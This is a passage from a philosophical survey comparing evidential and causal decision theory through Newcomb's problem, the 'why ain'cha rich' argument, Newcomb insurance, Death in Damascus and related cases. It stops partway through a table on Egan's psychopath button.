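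Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis's charge against EDT but don't think Newcomb's problem proves it. Philosophers still disagree about whether taking one box is irrational, and other theories recommend it for reasons unrelated to managing the news. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Under cohesive decision theory, you do what you would have wanted to commit yourself to at the beginning of your life, before anyone made a prediction. A better test would be a case where only EDT recommends the suspicious act.

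In their example, John's captors have secretly tossed a fair coin. They will release him unharmed if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First he spends two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light flashes. If the coin landed heads, each light is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. If it landed tails, the probabilities are reversed.

Whenever John sees a red light, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. The captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees a red light. He has just seen one, and he doesn't know which round he is in.

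If John doesn't pay, his credence that the coin landed tails should be 0.9. If he does pay, either both lights are red, or the first is green and the second is red. A red light followed by a green one is impossible, because he would have paid after the first. If both are red, his credence in tails should still be 0.9, since he has fixed the second light and it is no evidence about the coin. If the first is green and the second is red, the two lights cancel out and his credence should be 0.5. He doesn't know which sequence he is in, so his credence should be between 0.5 and 0.9, which makes paying good news.

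The exact figure depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round it is, and philosophers disagree about that. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid most of the disagreement by adding a second coin, which determines whether the bright light or the dim one comes first. Suppose that the light John saw was dim. If the dim light comes first, paying can't affect it, and it is red with probability 0.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails. If it comes second and John is someone who pays, the probabilities are 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Averaging over the two orders gives:

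| | Chance that the dim light is red after heads | Chance after tails | Credence in tails on seeing it red |
|---|---|---|---|
| John doesn't pay | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| John pays | 0.145 | 0.945 | 0.867 |

Paying raises the chance of a red light by 0.045 whether the coin landed heads or tails, so each red light is weaker evidence of tails. Although paying doesn't affect the coin, John's credence that he will be tortured is about 0.033 lower if he pays. EDT recommends paying, even if he ends up paying twice, as long as avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him. CDT and FDT recommend that he keep his money.

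The captors torture people who pay just as often as people who don't, and those who pay are a dollar or two poorer, so evidentialists can't reply that people who pay do better. Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone with migraines who pays a company to send false warnings as well as true ones, so that each warning is less alarming.

They also consider several objections. On one view of self-locating belief, John learns from seeing red only that at least one of the lights is red. In the version without the second coin, his credence in tails would then be 0.495/0.59, or about 0.84, whether or not he paid, and EDT would recommend not paying. The bright and dim lights avoid this problem because John can't have the same experience twice. For readers who think that forgetting is a failure of rationality, they suggest replacing the two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike.

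Isaacs and Levinstein also claim that the tickle defence can't help, because the evidence comes from John's choice, not his feelings beforehand. This seems a little hasty. If John could tell from his present inclinations what he chose, or will choose, in the other round, his choice now would give him no further evidence about it. But he would have to be extremely sure of this, since even slight further evidence matters when the alternative is torture.

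Ahmed prefers to reserve "ostrich-like" for theories that recommend changing your beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes you think everything is fine. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT doesn't recommend the pill. They don't mind what we call John's payment, as long as we recognise it as a mistake. Gallow, by contrast, thinks EDT is wrong to recommend managing the kind of news it does.

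I find it very hard to defend paying in this case, and the case seems to me the strongest argument here against EDT as a general theory. It is a weaker argument for CDT, because FDT recommends the same choice for John as CDT does but still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

### Actual value, free evidence and doing nothing

Some philosophers argue for CDT from general features that a decision theory should have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result published by Bacon in 2022, which gives the following argument:

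1. A rational agent maximises her expectation of actual value.
2. Only following CDT maximises that expectation.
3. So a rational agent follows CDT.

Spencer and Wells show how the two theories look in these terms, if we assume that there is always a fact about which outcome each act would produce. With v for a possible actual value,

U(A) = the sum, over every v, of P(the actual value of A is v) × v

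V(A) = the sum, over every v, of P(the actual value of A is v given A) × v

The actual value of the cold bath is 99 if the woman has the gene and −1 if she doesn't, whether or not she takes the bath. Her unconditional expectation of this value is 49, and her expectation conditional on bathing is 73.

An evidentialist may say that V is therefore also an expectation of actual value, but a conditional one. Bacon answers that no quantity in Jeffrey's theory plays the role of actual value. The bath example shows why V can't be an unconditional expectation of anything fixed by the facts. Suppose the facts in a world where the woman stays dry give the bath some value x. If she splits her credence equally between that world and one where she bathes and has the gene, V(bath) is 99, so x must be 99. If the second world is instead one where she bathes and lacks the gene, V(bath) is −1, so x must be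 −1. But x can't be both, because the facts in the dry world are the same in each case.

The evidentialist would reject the premise that a rational agent must maximise an unconditional expectation. They can also deny that there is always a fact about what an unchosen act would have led to, since V uses only the utilities of worlds where the agent does the act. The result shows clearly what EDT gives up, but this loss won't surprise someone who already thinks an act's value depends on the evidence it provides.

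The encyclopedia also reports that Nielsen showed in 2024 that only CDT respects the value of information:

1. A rational agent never expects free evidence to make her decision worse.
2. Only CDT guarantees this.
3. So a rational agent follows CDT.

EDT can violate the principle in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, and you unexpectedly get the chance to look in the closed box before you choose. Your credence that the million is there is 0.5, and looking isn't evidence either way. After looking, you should take both boxes under either theory, so looking first is worth 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000. Under EDT, taking one box without looking is worth 900,000, so you should refuse the free look. Under CDT, taking both boxes without looking is also worth 501,000, so looking does no harm.

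If the predictor also foresees whether you will look, EDT can even recommend paying a dollar to avoid finding out. Isaacs and Levinstein think this is less damaging than John's case, because you would be paying to prevent a later choice that you now regard as bad, whereas John's payment affects no later choice.

CDT follows the principle that free evidence is worth having whenever looking isn't itself a sign of the facts in question. When looking is such a sign, CDT can violate the principle, as Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) explains in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*. In an example adapted from Patrick Maher, a psychologist has put one coin in a white box and another in a black box. You can bet that the coin in the black box is heads up, and you may look in the white box first. Winning the bet is worth 1 unit and losing it is worth −2. If the psychologist expected you to look,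 he left the coin in the black box heads up.

His predictions are 60% reliable in the published example, but the effect is easier to see at 90%. Suppose also that he left the coin tails up if he expected you not to look, and that the coin in the white box is no evidence about the other one. After looking, your credence in heads would be 0.9 and you would expect to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 by betting, so you would bet. But if your credence in heads is 0.5 beforehand, CDT values that bet at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. CDT therefore recommends neither looking nor betting, which is worth 0, while EDT recommends looking.

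So the claim that only CDT respects free evidence is true only if we set such cases aside. An evidentialist can also object to the principle itself. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz notes that Savage's framework, in which the principle was first established, assumes that acts and states are probabilistically independent. That assumption fails in every conflict case. If looking in the box means losing the chance to choose an act that is a good sign, the evidentialist won't agree that looking is free.

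Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, gives an argument that doesn't depend on predictors or medical coincidences. In the paper's example, a computer usually works but sometimes freezes. Its owner knows nothing about repairs, and there is no repair shop nearby.

1. Leaving the computer alone won't change how likely it is to work.
2. Trying to repair it will make it less likely to work.
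3. A decision theory should allow the owner to accept both claims, and to conclude from them that it is best to leave the computer alone.
4. CDT allows this and EDT doesn't.

Vassend shows how this works in the version of CDT based on interventions, using a machine that runs only when two parts are in the same position. The first part is equally likely to be in either position, and the second follows it 90% of the time, so the machine runs with probability 0.9. If someone who can't see the first part forces the second into a position, the second no longer follows the first, and the probability falls to 0.5. Doing nothing leaves the connection and all the probabilities unchanged, so both of the owner's claims are true.

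Under EDT, an act's effect has to be measured using credences conditional on that act. Suppose the owner has credence 0.2 that they will interfere. Their overall credence that the machine will run is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. Learning that they will leave it alone raises this to 0.9, so by this measure even doing nothing makes a difference. In general, a weighted average is below its highest value whenever a lower value has any weight.

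Vassend presents this as a contradiction for every rational agent, assuming only that the agent's credences are consistent with some assignment of probabilities to the acts. The proof fails for an owner who is certain they will leave the machine alone, because that owner can accept both claims without contradiction. This exception doesn't matter much, since most people who are still deciding aren't that certain.

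The more important objection is that an evidentialist can reject the claim that doing nothing leaves the probability unchanged. They can say that it rises from 0.82 to 0.9 on learning that the owner will do nothing, and EDT still gives the right advice because 0.9 is greater than 0.5. Vassend replies that the owner could then no longer base their overall credence on how often the machine has run in the past. But that record comes from a machine that nobody interfered with, so it seems natural to use it for the credence conditional on leaving the machine alone. This is only a small problem for EDT, and since both theories recommend the same act, the example helps little with the cold bath.

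### Neal's impersonal problem

Neal believes that people go wrong about Newcomb's problem because they can't picture what connects their choice to the forecast. The impersonal problem, in which everyone gets the same forecast, makes this easier. Neal's argument approaches the original problem in stages:

1. Susan should smoke if a lesion causes both smoking and cancer and smoking itself is harmless.
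2. This is still true if the lesion influences her decision rule instead of her desires.
3. In the impersonal problem, unknown common causes connect your choice with what most people choose, so you should take both boxes there too.
4. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that sorts people into categories, the connection is of the same kind but more complicated.
5. So you should take both boxes from that predictor.

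Consider two towns of a hundred people each. In one, 70 people take one box, so the predictor puts a million in everyone's closed box. In the other, only 30 do, so everyone's closed box is empty.

| | Town where most take one box | Town where most take both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 70 people get $1,000,000 | 30 people get $0 |
| Take both boxes | 30 people get $1,001,000 | 70 people get $1,000 |

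Suppose you live in one of these towns but don't know which, and you regard yourself as typical. As before, your credence that the million is there should be 0.7 if you take one box and 0.3 if you take both, so the evidential value is 700,000 for taking one box and 301,000 for taking both.

Within each town, however, either everyone gets the million or no one does, so people who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than people who take one. People who take one box get more on average only because more of them live in the town with the money. Taking one box doesn't move you to that town, so it seems you would give up $1,000 for nothing.

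An evidentialist can reply that the averages over both towns matter because you don't know which town you live in. Evidentialists who rely on the tickle defence can also stop Neal's argument earlier, by accepting the first stage and rejecting the second, in which Susan learns nothing from her craving. Neal's stages are persuasive mainly to people who think Susan should smoke because smoking won't hurt her.

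Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor might be using church membership, library records, bowling scores or something else. Neal thinks that if you knew exactly how your choice was connected to the forecast, you should clearly take both boxes, and that since this is true whatever the connection is, you should take both even if you don't know what it is.

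If knowing the connection includes knowing which of the relevant traits you have, EDT also recommends taking both boxes, as it did for participants who knew their category. But concluding from this that you should take both boxes without that knowledge requires the inference that Ahmed rejected in the case of the informed friend.

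## The case for choosing the good sign

Jeffrey thought that a person who can choose which news to make true may as well choose good news. The woman deciding whether to take a cold bath can join the bathers, who average 73 units, or everyone else, who average 26.

Defenders of causal decision theory (CDT), often called causalists, reply that her choice doesn't affect her genes, so evidentialists need to explain why evidence about her genes should count in her decision. Evidentialists usually answer that people who choose good signs tend to do better than people who avoid the harm, and that anyone can see this in advance.

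### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis reported in 1981 that people who took one box had started taunting people who took both: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Arif Ahmed and Huw Price turned the taunt into an argument, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out in four steps:

1. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has a higher average return than taking both.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
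3. So taking one box foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits anyone facing the problem to an option that is foreseeably worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000.

Causalists accept these figures but don't accept that an act is rational because it does better on average. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that the two averages are the evidential values of the acts, so a premise that rational people choose the act with the highest average return would assume EDT. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem get richer than people who follow CDT, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT is a good guide.

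### Riches for the irrational

Lewis argued instead that the predictor put the money in the box before anyone chose, so the irrational choice was "richly pre-rewarded" and the rational one wasn't. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz points out that the two groups had different options. Anyone who took one box and got the million could have had $1,001,000. Most people who took both could have had only $1,000 or nothing, and they took the $1,000. Schwarz compares them to guests at a dinner where supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu and supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The supporters of CDT eat better because they were offered better food, which is no evidence for their theory.

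Ahmed grants that taking both boxes is better whatever situation the agent is in, but thinks this "looks beside the point". Schwarz thinks it is the whole point, because practical rationality is about doing as well as you can with what you have.

Wells illustrates Lewis's reply with a game called Bluecomb. An observer puts the million in the opaque box if you appear to have blue eyes, and otherwise leaves it empty. Blue, who has blue eyes, plays every month and takes one box. Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue soon becomes far richer than Green, although Blue needlessly gives up $1,000 each month and Green makes no mistakes. If people with blue eyes tended to take one box, a theory that recommended taking one box would have rich followers but would still be a bad theory.

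In Bluecomb, Blue knows the colour of her own eyes, so taking one box gives her no evidence about the money, and both EDT and CDT recommend taking both. An evidentialist can therefore say that Blue should compare herself only with other blue-eyed people, among whom those who take both boxes do better. In Newcomb's problem, you don't know of any such trait in yourself. Bluecomb shows that average winnings can mislead, but not that they mislead someone who has no further evidence about which group she belongs to.

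Wells thinks good results are evidence of good choices only when people had equal opportunities. In one of his examples, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Watson takes it for free every month and gains $1,000 on average, while Dudley pays every month and loses $2,000 on average. They get the cheque equally often, so Watson's better results reflect better choices.

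This test is hard to apply to Newcomb's problem without taking sides. A fair comparison should presumably allow people's situations to differ only in what they choose and in what their choices make a difference to. If "make a difference" means causal influence, we have to compare people who had the same amount in the opaque box, and those who took both boxes did better. If it means providing evidence, the contents of the box may differ along with the choice, and those who took one box did better. Each side's idea of a fair comparison therefore presupposes its own theory of rational choice. Lewis called the result a standoff, and Terence Horgan, who opposed CDT, called it a stalemate. That seems right, since the riches of people who take one box give neither an evidentialist nor a causalist a reason to change her mind.

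### Which long run to compare

Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, tries to get further with a dialogue between two game-show contestants. Erica took one box and won a million dollars, and Chloe took both and won a thousand. The predictor is 90% reliable. Erica asks Chloe to imagine each of them making the same choice over and over again, so that luck evens out. Chloe replies that there would be more money on the table in Erica's long run than in hers. The average winnings would be:

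| | In the long run of someone who takes one box | In the long run of someone who takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares her $900,000 with Chloe's $101,000. Chloe thinks they should compare the two acts within the same long run, where taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more.

Chloe first proposes that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in your own long run. Erica answers with games in which this test makes every option irrational. In one, envelope Y always contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take Y and nothing otherwise. The predictor is again 90% reliable. If you take X, you average $10 and could have had $20. If you take Y, you get $20 and could have averaged $90 with X.

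After failing to find a single long run that is fair to both of them, Chloe compares the amounts that people squander. Taking X squanders $10 and taking Y squanders $70, so she would take X. In the original game, taking one box squanders $1,000, while taking both earns $1,000 more than the alternative would have. Chloe concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create by their choices, not the wealth they end up with, since we don't think someone is a wise investor just because they inherited a fortune.

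Erica suggests measuring what people earn by how much richer they are after the game. Chloe then imagines that the producers had paid any million into the contestants' bank accounts the day before. Erica would still have left the $1,000 behind, but she would have finished the game no richer than she started. Only the timing of the payment differs between the two games, so Chloe thinks Erica should get the same credit in both. Erica replies that leaving the thousand is evidence that the millions are there, and that this is enough for her to take credit for them, but neither persuades the other.

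Chloe's distinction is natural when the money is already in the bank. It is less attractive in the envelope game, where she expects to average $10 while Erica gets $20 every time. To defend her choice, Chloe has to say that Erica wasted a much better opportunity, one that people who take X almost never have.

### Shocks at Newcomb University

Stories about money may make it too easy to side with the rich. Elga's *Newcomb University* (2020) presents the dispute as a short play about electric shocks. Professor Causey shows a visitor, Ms. Neutra, around a building and keeps sticking a finger in the electrical outlets, getting a painful shock each time. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts that they will, it gives them a shock for touching it and a slightly worse one for not touching it. If it predicts that they won't, it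 gives no shocks, and it plays a pleasant melody if they touch it after all. So touching the outlet is better whichever prediction it has made. But the scanners are so accurate that nobody has ever heard the melody, and the only people who get shocked are experts like Causey.

A week later, Neutra visits Professor Evidentia, who prepares to shock her with a stun gun for her own good. Last week, a device predicted whether Evidentia would do this. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave Neutra twenty equally painful shocks that week. Evidentia therefore expects Neutra to suffer one shock in total if she fires and twenty if she doesn't. Neutra remembers whether she was shocked last week and offers to tell Evidentia. Evidentia refuses to listen, because either answer would convince her that firing was pointless.

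The device then turns out to have scanned Neutra by mistake, so Neutra must decide whether to shock Evidentia. By her own reasoning, Evidentia should think Neutra ought to fire. But she knows what happened to her last week and doesn't want another shock.

Neutra thinks that both professors are irrational. The professors reply that their situations are the same in every way that matters, so anyone who would leave the outlets alone should also fire the stun gun. Elga agrees with them and doesn't think we should look for a theory on which both are irrational. He concludes that each side needs to explain why the opposite answer is so tempting. Perhaps we can't help suspecting that Causey's outlets are ordinary ones, or that Evidentia's device is just a smoke detector.

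The play is a good test of how much weight to put on results. Causey's shocks dramatize the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, and Evidentia's covered ears dramatize the argument from the informed friend. Someone who finds only one of the scenes absurd may be reacting to the details of the story rather than to the argument.

### Games that evidentialists lose

If average winnings show which theory is rational, evidentialists should never predictably do worse than their rivals. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius thought he had found a case where they do. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of baseball games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game, Mary must take one of two bets:

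| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

Just before a bettor chooses between the Yankees and the Red Sox, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win or lose her bet. If she is going to win, she would rather win $2 on the Red Sox than $1 on the Yankees. If she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1 on the Red Sox than $2 on the Yankees. So if she follows EDT, she always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average. Arntzenius argued that a follower of CDT would always bet on the Yankees and gain 70 cents a game on average.

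Ahmed and Price (2011) object in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averages over the wrong bets. Once the predictor has told Mary that she will win, the relevant bets are winning ones, and among those the Red Sox pay more. If she has been told that she will lose, the relevant bets are losing ones, and among those the Red Sox cost less. Ahmed compares Mary to someone who has felt faint all weekend and is wondering whether to pay for a medical check-up. People who have check-ups are ill much more often than people who don't, but that average is irrelevant to someone who already knows she is probably ill.

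Schwarz replies that this defines the population by the evidence the agent has when she decides, then compares average returns within it. That is EDT's own method, so the argument for EDT now has EDT as a premise. Schwarz would instead group people by the facts they can't control, such as the contents of the opaque box, but admits that this begs the question too.

Arntzenius's example has another problem, however we choose the population. Wells shows that a causalist who understands her own theory can't expect to always bet on the Yankees. Suppose the predictor says she will lose. Betting on the Yankees has the higher causal utility only if her credence that they will win is above 2/3. But if she is sure she will bet on the Yankees and knows she will lose, she should be sure the Yankees won't win. CDT then recommends the Red Sox. Both she and an evidentialist would pay a small fee to silence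 the predictor for the whole series.

Wells has a better example, based on the box with the cheque or the invoice. A fair coin still decides what is in the box. A predictor, whom we can treat as perfect, has forecast whether you will buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free, and then set a light. The light is on if the box contains the cheque and the forecast was "free". It is off if the box contains the invoice and the forecast was "buy". In the other two cases, the predictor tossed another coin to set it. You may look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

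The evidential values, leaving out the $2,000 fee, are:

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Without looking | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

If the light is on and you buy the box, for example, the forecast must have been "buy". With that forecast, the light would be off if the box contained an invoice, so the box must contain the cheque. If you take the box for free instead, the chance of a cheque is only 2/3.

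Under EDT, you would therefore buy the box after looking, whatever you saw. An evidentialist who knows this about herself expects to lose $2,000 if she looks, so she pays the fee, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks, takes the box for free anyway and gains $1,000 on average. Both get the cheque half the time, so Wells concludes that the causalist's higher average return shows that she chooses better.

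An evidentialist might say that she would do just as well if she could commit herself in advance to taking the box for free. Wells answers that the causalist can't commit herself either, and doesn't need to. Ahmed objects that the evidentialist and the causalist aren't in the same situation at the first stage, because each expects to follow her own theory later. Weatherson replies that expectations also differ in Newcomb's problem, where someone about to take one box thinks the million is there and someone about to take both thinks it isn't. If different expectations make a comparison unfair, then the original argument for taking one box also relies on an unfair comparison.

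Weatherson's own example avoids Ahmed's complaint. You see the result of a fair coin toss and announce "Up" or "Down". A predictor who can't see the coin then guesses how it landed. Before the game, this predictor forecast almost perfectly what you would announce after heads and what you would announce after tails. Your payoffs are:

| | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
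| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone announces Up. The theories differ only about what to do after tails. If the forecast was that you would announce Up after tails too, the predictor learns nothing from "Up", and "Down" is unexpected. The predictor guesses at random after either announcement, so Up averages 34 and Down averages 22. If the forecast was that you would announce Down after tails, the predictor takes "Up" to mean heads and "Down" to mean tails, so Up yields 40 and Down yields 44.

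An evidentialist expects the forecast to match her choice, so after tails she compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and announces Down. The predictor can therefore always tell from her announcement how the coin landed. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

Causal decision theories disagree about the choice after tails, because neither announcement dominates the other. Weatherson uses Gallow's theory, the rule Chloe reached in the dialogue. If you announce Up, Down would have earned 12 less, and if you announce Down, Up would have earned only 4 less, so you should announce Up. The predictor then learns nothing from your announcements, and you average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127, about three times the evidentialist's average.

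Weatherson doesn't take this to show that EDT is false. Replacing the 400 with another positive payoff, x, changes neither player's choices, because everyone still announces Up after heads and x doesn't affect what happens after tails. But the follower of Gallow's theory then averages (108 + x)/4, which is less than 42 if x is below 60. So which theory makes people richer depends on a number that is irrelevant to the only choice on which they differ. Arntzenius's own version of CDT agrees with EDT about announcing Down, so its followers would also average 42.

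The averages here measure which theory it would have been best to adopt before the game, not what to do once the coin has landed. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also concludes that evidentialists' greater wealth in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalise. The examples don't refute EDT either, unless one accepts Wells's test. But an evidentialist who relies on the "why ain'cha rich?" argument needs to explain why it counts only when evidentialists end up richer.

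### Newcomb insurance

Causalists face awkward cases too. In the Adversarial Offer, a seller who can predict buyers' choices tempts causalists to pay for boxes that are probably empty. Another case is Newcomb insurance, a two-stage game that Ahmed devised to answer the causalist complaint that anyone who takes one box knows she could have done better by taking both.

The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing what you have won, you must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

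| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

CDT recommends betting "right" whenever your credence that the forecast was right is above 0.75. You are almost certain that it was right, so CDT will recommend that bet when the time comes. If you foresee this at the first stage, taking one box has a causal utility of 200q − 75, where q is your credence that the forecast was "one box", and taking both has a causal utility of 25. So CDT recommends taking one box if q is above 0.5 and both if it is below.

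A causalist who expects to take both boxes does so, bets "right" and gets $25. She could have got $75, whatever the forecast, by taking one box and betting "wrong". A causalist who expects to take one box gets $125 if the forecast was right, but she would have got $50 more, whatever the forecast, by taking both boxes and betting "wrong". In each case, she knows in advance that another sequence of choices would do better. Ahmed concludes that causalists have no good reason to apply the "could have done better" principle to single choices when their own theory violates it for sequences.

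Schwarz replies on behalf of the causalists in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. When you choose boxes, you don't directly control how you will bet, so you should treat your later self much like another person. Two people can each do as well as possible and still get a worse result than they could have got together. Someone who took one box and bet "right" also has no real reason to regret taking one box, because if she had taken both, she would still have bet "right" and would have got $25 instead of $125.

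This is a reasonable defence of CDT, but it also helps the evidentialist in Wells's game. She too makes the best choice by her own standard at each stage, and loses money because she can't control what she will do later. If losing money over a sequence of choices doesn't count against CDT in Newcomb insurance, it is less clear that it should count against EDT when she pays to avoid seeing the light.

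Neal objects that the insurance game would require fantastic technology, while a realistic predictor could run the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Neal thinks that if the predictor simulated people's thoughts, CDT's advice might be unstable at first, but reasonable ways of dealing with the instability would lead to a sensible decision. The objection matters if we trust our intuitions only about cases that could happen. But it doesn't explain why CDT should give different advice when you choose a box and a bet together than when you choose them one after the other.

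### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander thinks the dispute has lasted partly because people claim that one theory "does better" without defining what that means. Sjölander proposes scoring each theory by the average utility people would have if everyone followed it. This is the perspective of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow a theory, perhaps through education.

Sjölander proves that CDT scores at least as well as any theory that makes everyone choose the same act, which includes EDT. The proof assumes that the beliefs people need to apply their theory are correct, and that following a theory affects their welfare only through what they choose. In the smoking lesion case, on the earlier figures and with half the population getting cancer whatever they do, people average −4 if everyone follows CDT and smokes, and −5 if everyone follows EDT and abstains. Abstaining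 may be a good sign for an individual, but making everyone abstain wouldn't reduce the number of people with the lesion.

Sjölander also proposes "personal decision theory", under which each person chooses the act that she expects to be best for her, not the act that is best on average in the population. Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% abstaining, and that everyone gets 1 unit from the act that suits them and 0 from the other. On Sjölander's definition of CDT, everyone smokes and the average payoff is 0.6, whereas under personal decision theory everyone does what suits them and the average payoff is 1.

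Sjölander proves that no theory can beat personal decision theory under the same assumptions, but this result follows mostly from the assumptions themselves. In personal decision theory, having correct beliefs means knowing exactly how each act would turn out for you, and nobody could do better than someone who knew that. Most causalists would also say that CDT already tells people to use everything they know about themselves. Sjölander suspects that some authors have understood CDT this way, but finds no clear statement of that reading.

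In Newcomb's problem, the theory people follow can affect their welfare in another way, because the predictor may detect it. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a "both boxes" forecast would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. With the usual prizes, and a predictor accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, CDT's score minus EDT's is

1,000 − 1,000,000 × Δ

so CDT scores higher only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor uses only people's age, sex and education, teaching them a different theory won't change the forecasts. Δ is then 0, and CDT is ahead by $1,000 per person. If the predictor can detect the theory itself, perhaps from eye movements or brain activity, Δ might be 0.8, and EDT would be ahead by $799,000. Personal decision theory scores the same as CDT, as long as the predictor treats theories with the same recommendation alike.

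A causalist can accept all of this. If a policy-maker's lessons would cause the predictor to put the million in more boxes, then under causal decision theory the policy-maker should teach people to take one box. But the lessons work only if they come before the prediction, and someone standing in front of the boxes is choosing after it.

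## Acts that are evidence about their own effects

In Newcomb's problem, a person's choice is evidence of how much money is probably in the boxes, but not of how much she gains by so choosing, because taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the forecast was. In other decisions, an act is evidence about its own effects, and some philosophers who favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem think CDT's recommendations are bad in those cases.

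### Two kinds of news

Suppose the gene in the cold bath example no longer protects anyone from disease and has no effect on people who stay dry. A cold bath leaves non-carriers 10 units better off, but it strains carriers' hearts and leaves them 6 units worse off.

| | Gene | No gene |
|---|---|---|
| Cold bath | −6 | 10 |
| No bath | 0 | 0 |

As before, half the population and 74% of bathers have the gene. For a woman whose credence that she has the gene is 0.5, the bath has a causal utility of 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 10 = 2, so according to CDT, she should bathe. But of every 50 people who bathe, 37 lose 6 units and 13 gain 10, an average loss of 1.84. The gene does nothing by itself, so bathers start out no worse off than other people, and the bath causes their average loss.

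In the original example, the woman would learn from bathing that she probably had a valuable gene. That is news about how good the world already is, and Gallow agrees with other causalists that she should ignore it, because the bath doesn't give her the gene. In the new example, she would learn from bathing that the bath was probably hurting her. The reason for ignoring good news about her genes doesn't apply, because the bath itself would cause the injury. CDT excludes both kinds of news by replacing P(K given A) with P(K).

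The weights of the states can affect the choice only if the difference in value between the two acts varies from state to state. In the original example, the bath is worse by 1 in both states, so it is the worse act whatever the weights are. In the new example, the bath is worse by 6 in one state and better by 10 in the other, so the choice depends on whether the gene has a weight of 0.5 or 0.74.

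CDT takes account of this evidence once the woman begins to expect that she will bathe. If p is her credence that she will, her credence in the gene is 0.26 + 0.48p, and the bath's causal utility is 5.84 − 7.68p, which is positive only while p is below about 0.76. CDT therefore recommends the bath while she is undecided, but not once she is nearly sure she will take it.

### Death in Damascus

In 1978, Gibbard and Harper described a decision in which CDT's advice keeps reversing. In Gallow's version, you must go to either Aleppo or Damascus. Death is already waiting in the city he predicted you would choose. You will die if you go there and live if you go to the other city, and living is worth 10 units to you. Death tends to guess Damascus. The probability that he is in the city you choose is 0.9 if you choose Damascus but only 0.6 if you choose Aleppo.

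Let a be your credence that you will go to Aleppo. Then

U(Aleppo) = 10 × [0.4a + 0.9(1 − a)] = 9 − 5a

U(Damascus) = 10 × [0.6a + 0.1(1 − a)] = 1 + 5a

Aleppo has the higher utility when a, your probability of going there, is below 4/5, and Damascus does when a is above 4/5. If you are evenly undecided, the utilities are 6.5 for Aleppo and 3.5 for Damascus, so you should go to Aleppo. Once you have decided to go there, a is 1 and the utilities are 4 and 6, so you should go to Damascus. If you then decide on Damascus, a is 0 and the utilities are 9 and 1, so you should go to Aleppo. EDT assigns 4 to Aleppo and 1 to Damascus whatever the value of a, so it always recommends Aleppo.

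Gallow finds it most disturbing that anyone can predict these reversals. Before deciding, you already knew that going to Aleppo would be evidence that Death was there. A decision theory should use such information before it recommends an act.

A causalist might reply that some decisions have no right answer. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood allows that Death in Damascus may be one of them, but thinks this reply won't work for a case the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007.

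### The psychopath button

Egan's character Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. Paul would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would rather live in a world with them than die. He is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Wedgwood gives the outcomes these utilities:

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
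| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

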